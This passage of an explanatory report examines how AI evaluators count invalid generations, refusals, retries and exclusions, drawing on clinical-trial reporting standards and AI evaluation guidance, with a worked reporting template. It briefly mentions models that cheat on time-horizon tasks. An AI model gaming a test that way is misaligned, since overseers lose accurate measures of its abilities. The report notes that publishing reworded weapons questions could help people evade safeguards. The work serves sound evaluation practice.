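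METR uses the same task lengths for every model, so an error in the human times can make all the horizons too short or too long, but it is unlikely to change the models' order. The treatment of cheating, however, changes the horizons of only the models that cheat, and it changes them most when they cheat on long tasks.

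## How to report retries and exclusions

METR published GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon under three rules for counting cheating, so readers could see how much the choice of rule changed the result. A single percentage would not show this. Medical researchers faced a similar problem long before AI evaluators did, because patients stop taking their medicine, switch treatments or drop out before a trial ends, and researchers have to decide how to count them.

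### What clinical trials do about missing patients

Suppose 100 patients get a new drug. Thirty stop taking it because of side effects, and 3 of them recover. Of the 70 who continue, 42 recover. An intention-to-treat analysis includes all patients in their assigned group, so the recovery rate is 45%. A per-protocol analysis includes only the patients who followed the treatment plan, so the rate is 60%. If 50 of 100 patients recover on an older drug that nobody stops taking, the new drug looks worse in the intention-to-treat analysis and better in the per-protocol analysis. Similarly, model A lost to model B under the count-as-wrong rule and won under the drop rule.

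In clinical trials, researchers usually prefer intention-to-treat analysis for the main result because random assignment makes the two groups comparable, and removing patients afterwards can undo this. In AI evaluations, models are comparable because they all get the same questions, and dropping generations can undo this too.

However, the count-as-wrong rule isn't quite the same as intention-to-treat. In the example, the researchers followed the patients who stopped and knew that three had recovered. If they had lost contact with those patients, keeping them in the denominator would not have revealed their outcomes. Researchers testing ways to quit smoking often assume that participants who lose contact are still smoking. This assumption about missing results is a closer match for the count-as-wrong rule.

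The CONSORT 2025 statement, a reporting standard for randomised trials, has a 30-item checklist and a flow diagram. The diagram shows how many people the researchers assessed, assigned to each treatment, lost track of and included in the analysis, with reasons for the losses. The checklist also covers how the researchers handled missing data.

Drug regulators expect researchers to make some of these decisions before a trial starts. In 2019 the International Council for Harmonisation, which brings together regulators and drug companies, adopted a guideline called E9(R1). Researchers who follow it define in advance what they want to estimate, including how they will treat events such as a patient stopping the drug. The guideline describes five strategies for handling such events, and each has a rough counterpart in AI evaluation.

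| Strategy | In a trial | In an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use the patient's outcome whatever happened along the way | Grade the final answer even if the model wrote out forbidden steps or a fallback model supplied it |
| Composite | Treat stopping the drug as a failure | Count an invalid generation as wrong |
| Hypothetical | Estimate the outcome if the patient had not stopped | Estimate the forced-answer score |
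| While on treatment | Use the patient's condition up to the point of stopping | Grade an agent's unfinished work when it reaches a limit |
| Principal stratum | Study only patients who would not stop under either treatment | Compare two models only on questions that both would answer |

The drop rule doesn't match any of these strategies. It keeps the questions that the model happened to answer, while the last strategy concerns questions the model would answer on every attempt. Model A has no such questions, because it produces an invalid generation one time in ten even on the easy ones.

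An evaluator can ask a model the same question again for very little money, whereas a patient can't go back to the start of a medical trial. The evaluator therefore partly controls how many questions end up without an answer. The evaluator can also retry some failures and not others, which is a risk that trials don't have. AI evaluations need a reporting item for a retry limit, which CONSORT lacks because trials don't need one.

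A refusal is also model behavior that the evaluator may want to measure. By contrast, researchers learn nothing about a drug when a patient drops out of the trial because they moved to another city.

### What AI guidance covers

In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. NIST took comments until 31 March and asked which important practices were missing.

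Government bodies from nine countries and the European Union built on this draft in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). They advise evaluators to keep full logs, sort failures into categories, and decide whether a problem justifies rerunning part of the evaluation. They also note that how several attempts are combined, such as with pass@k, affects what a score measures, but they give no rule for scoring a failed generation. They recommend software such as Inspect partly because it handles errors in a standard way, although its settings also determine which failures count.

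*What information should AI evaluators share?*, advice published by the Canadian government's industry department (ISED), doesn't mention failed generations, retries or exclusions. It warns that a model used to count refusals can make systematic mistakes, and it suggests that people check some of the outputs. To show why confidence intervals matter, it uses the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right, with an interval from 74% to 89%. If the evaluator had started with 120 questions and dropped 20 invalid answers, the score over all 120 could be as low as 69%, which is outside that interval.

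The most detailed of these standards is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a set of 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed it with feedback from 23 outside experts. Its summary checklist has no item on failed generations, retries or exclusions. The nearest criterion, on the number of questions, requires developers who use only part of a test to give the size of the full test and explain how they chose that part. Applied to SWE-bench Verified, this criterion would require OpenAI to explain how it chose 477 of the 500 problems.

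The criterion doesn't cover questions the developer asked but the model failed to answer. McCaslin and colleagues give an example of good reporting in which the testing runs "included all 48 questions". That statement would still be true if the model had left 15 of them blank and the developer had dropped those from the score. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used STREAM to assess three developers' reports from spring 2025. Adding a criterion for invalid generations to STREAM would let such assessments cover them.

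According to the International Network, the EU's Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (whether results hold outside the test) and reproducibility. The requirement is in an appendix to the code's safety chapter. Retry and exclusion rules matter for at least reproducibility, since nobody can reliably reproduce a score without knowing them.

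The nearest thing in AI guidance to the E9(R1) approach is another NIST document, AI 800-3. It distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider range of questions they represent, so that evaluators can specify which one they are estimating. Evaluators still need to decide how to count a generation that contains no valid answer. Zhang and colleagues' formula for the variance of a score also requires this decision to have been made already, because it treats every generation as either right or wrong.

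### Matching the rule to the question

A company that plans to use a model needs to know how often the model will return a right answer. The count-as-wrong rule measures this as long as the evaluator retries only when the company's product would. Model A scores 39% if the product makes a single request and 44.7% if it retries once after an invalid generation. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues for treating reliability as an objective separate from accuracy.

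The drop rule suits someone who already has an answer from the model and wants to know how far to trust it, as long as the evaluator publishes the validity rate beside the score. A researcher who wants easy and hard questions to count equally needs the mean of s instead.

For a dangerous capability, the developer needs to know how high the true success rate could be. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, the developer decides in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill in solving laboratory problems. Model A would score below 60% if invalid generations were counted as wrong, but above 60% if they were dropped. Setting the threshold in advance therefore doesn't prevent a biased decision if the developer can choose the exclusion rule afterwards.

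The worst-case bounds for model A's forced-answer score, 39% and 79%, lie on either side of the threshold, so one attempt per question isn't enough to tell whether the score is above or below it. Retries can be enough if the developer assumes that invalid generations would have been right no more often than valid ones. With up to five generations per question, the forced-answer score is then at most 56.7%. On a test of 1,000 questions, allowing for sampling error raises that limit to 59.8%, barely under the threshold. The developer could then rule out the skill, but it should state the assumption.

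The International Network recommends using average accuracy to describe typical performance and worst-case statistics to assess risk. When answers are missing, the worst case for a customer is the score with all of them counted as wrong, while for someone worried that the model could help build weapons, it is the score with all of them counted as right.

### Whether there should be one default rule

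A single default would make scores from different evaluators easier to compare and stop evaluators from choosing a rule after seeing the results. With a limit of two generations, an evaluator can truthfully report model A's score as 39.0%, 44.7%, 59.6% or 65.0%, depending on the rule, and a company selling a product has an obvious reason to prefer 65.0%.

Counting unanswered questions as wrong, as *JMed48k* does, is the natural choice for a standard rule because it keeps the denominator fixed and a model gains nothing by declining hard questions. But it works badly when a model refuses dangerous questions or a hosting company causes the failures. ISED objects more generally that overly rigid reporting standards can encourage gaming.

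A default rule also can't fix an evaluation that is missing too much information, as METR found when it applied its standard cheating rule to Sol.

Standardising the counts makes more sense than standardising the score. If every evaluator published the number of right, wrong and invalid generations at each attempt, readers could calculate the score under most rules. Evaluators could then choose the main score to suit their purpose, as long as they chose it before seeing the results. For public rankings, the best main score is still one that counts invalid generations as wrong, with retries for logged faults that occurred before the model wrote anything. For dangerous capabilities, the main result should be a range.

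### A template, filled in

The table applies this to a larger version of the two-group example. Model A takes a no-reasoning test with 500 easy and 500 hard questions, and the evaluator allows two generations per question. The causes of the invalid generations and the reviewer details are invented. The other results are the averages expected from model A's validity and accuracy rates.

| Item | Entry for model A |
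|---|---|
| Purpose, fixed in advance | To measure how often the model delivers a right answer without visible reasoning, with one retry |
| Questions | 1,000; the evaluator removed none |
| Generations | 1,000 first attempts and 400 retries |
| Valid generations | 600 first attempts (390 right) and 150 retries (57 right) |
| Invalid generations by cause | 540 with forbidden reasoning, 80 refusals, 30 blank |
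| Retry trigger and limit | Any invalid generation; at most two generations per question |
| Treatment after the limit | The question counts as wrong |
| Who judged validity | A program, with a human reviewer for unclear cases; neither had the answer key |
| Main score | 44.7% (447 of 1,000) |
| Same data, unanswered questions dropped | 59.6% (447 of 750) |
| First attempts only | 39.0% with invalid generations counted as wrong, 65.0% with them dropped |
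| Worst-case bounds | 39.0% to 79.0% for the forced-answer score; 44.7% to 69.7% for the mean of s |
| Questions without a valid answer | 250 (5 easy, 245 hard) |

The 59.6% is so high because almost all of the unanswered questions are hard, as the last row shows. If the evaluator had no difficulty ratings, another model's accuracy on the 250 lost questions would serve the same purpose.

Evaluators should list valid generations separately for each attempt. Model A's validity rate is 60% on first attempts but only 37.5% on retries, because most of the retries go to hard questions. The rate over all 1,400 generations is 53.6%. Publishing only that figure would understate how often the model gives a valid response to a single request.

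The entry on who judged validity matters because some decisions are close. A reviewer who can see that an answer is right may be more willing to overlook a line of forbidden reasoning. If that happened on 30 of the questions that would otherwise have had no valid answer, the main score would rise by 3 points. Keeping the answer key from the reviewer prevents this. Medical researchers often take a similar precaution by not telling the person who assesses a patient which treatment the patient received. Withholding the key doesn't help much when the reviewer can easily tell that the answer is right without it.

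Evaluators need to separately list the questions they remove as faulty, with the reason. Zhang and colleagues searched a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems for faulty questions by picking out those on which a Llama model kept giving similar answers that were almost always wrong. A manual check of the 18 questions this produced showed that 8 were mislabelled or ambiguous. Removing all 18 without the check would have raised the model's score by about 1.3 points, even though the other 10 were sound questions that the model got wrong.

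A table comparing several models needs a column for each one. If the evaluator limits the comparison to questions that every model answered, the table should also show, for each model, how many questions the evaluator dropped because that model didn't answer them.

### Testing whether a conclusion depends on the rule

When the choice of rule doesn't affect a conclusion, an evaluator can show this by repeating the analysis under other rules. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) did this in *GYROval*, a study of cultural values. They gave 20 models 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible choices that reflect opposite values, and recorded how often each model chose one side. Neither choice counts as correct, so the results aren't success rates, but they can still depend on how missing answers are handled.

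One study tested whether the models stay in the same order when the topic of the scenario changes, or when they act as advisers instead of judging someone else's behaviour. It used Kendall's W, which equals 1 when all the rankings agree and is lower when they differ. In English, 1.79% of the 148,500 responses were blank, unreadable or refusals, and the main analysis drops them.

As a check, Didenko and colleagues filled the gaps with the model's most common answer to the same scenario, which changed no value of W by more than 0.0051. They also tried pooling all valid responses instead of averaging within each scenario first, excluding scenarios with fewer than five valid responses, and keeping a scenario they had accidentally included twice. They count 48 specifications. Among the eight versions they report for each value of W, the widest range was 0.716 to 0.741.

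The check on missing answers is weaker than it looks. Didenko and colleagues filled only 1,518 of the 2,658 gaps with the model's most common answer to the same scenario. The other 1,140 match the 38 cases in which a model gave no valid answer in any of its 30 attempts at a scenario, which left no most common answer to use. YandexGPT, for example, never gave a valid answer to almost 5% of the scenarios. Filling the 1,518 gaps could hardly have changed the result, because most of the models gave nearly the same answer every time at temperature zero.

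A stricter test would assign all of a model's missing answers to one side and then to the other. This could move YandexGPT's overall share by nearly 5 points, perhaps enough to swap its rank with that of a model with a similar share. Most models had answers for every scenario, so the test probably wouldn't overturn the main finding that the broad order is fairly stable.

Repeating an analysis many times also covers only the choices the researchers thought to vary. In the study by Didenko and colleagues, YandexGPT and Alice AI LLM gave identical results on every scenario they answered. The researchers point out that they effectively tested 19 models, but none of the variations they list removes the duplicate.

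In the two-group example, the claim that model A is better than model B fails the same test, but the claim that model A does much better on easy questions than on hard ones passes. Model A scores 72% on easy questions and 6% on hard ones under the count-as-wrong rule, and 80% and 20% under the drop rule.

### What fuller reporting costs

Most of the template takes little work to fill in, because the information is already in the log. If the software saved every attempt, the evaluator can also calculate the score under another rule without generating new responses. An evaluator with little space can report the essential counts in two sentences: "Of 1,000 questions, the model gave valid answers to 600 at the first attempt (390 right) and to another 150 at the second (57 right). It gave no valid answer to the remaining 250."

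Retries and manual checks take more time and compute. The 400 retries in the example add 40% to the number of generations, which matters when each generation is an agent run lasting hours. If a person spent a minute on each of the 650 invalid generations, the review would take almost 11 hours. Checking a random sample would be faster and would usually be enough to estimate how often the program was wrong. The sample should include some outputs that the program accepted, since it can also miss forbidden reasoning.

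Evaluators sometimes adjust a prompt until fewer generations are invalid. The International Network advises them to tune the prompt on separate questions and suggests keeping 20 to 30% of a test for the final score. If 250 of the 1,000 questions were kept, the standard error of model A's first-attempt score would double, from 1.5 points to 3.1. The score would be less precise, but tuning the prompt on the same questions could bias it by an unknown amount.

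Developers also work to tight schedules. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that developers write their reports under commercial pressure, and they tried to keep STREAM from adding much work. They found that a few sentences satisfy many of its criteria. Reporting counts of invalid generations should be no harder than meeting the existing criteria.

Safety is a better reason to withhold details. A public list of which weapons questions a model refused, and which it answered after they were reworded, could help someone get around its safeguards. ISED recommends sharing such information only with trusted bodies. Under STREAM, a developer can likewise leave out sensitive details if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party confirms this in the report. Neither concern applies to the number of refusals, the retry limit or the score under each rule,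 which a developer can publish without revealing any questions.
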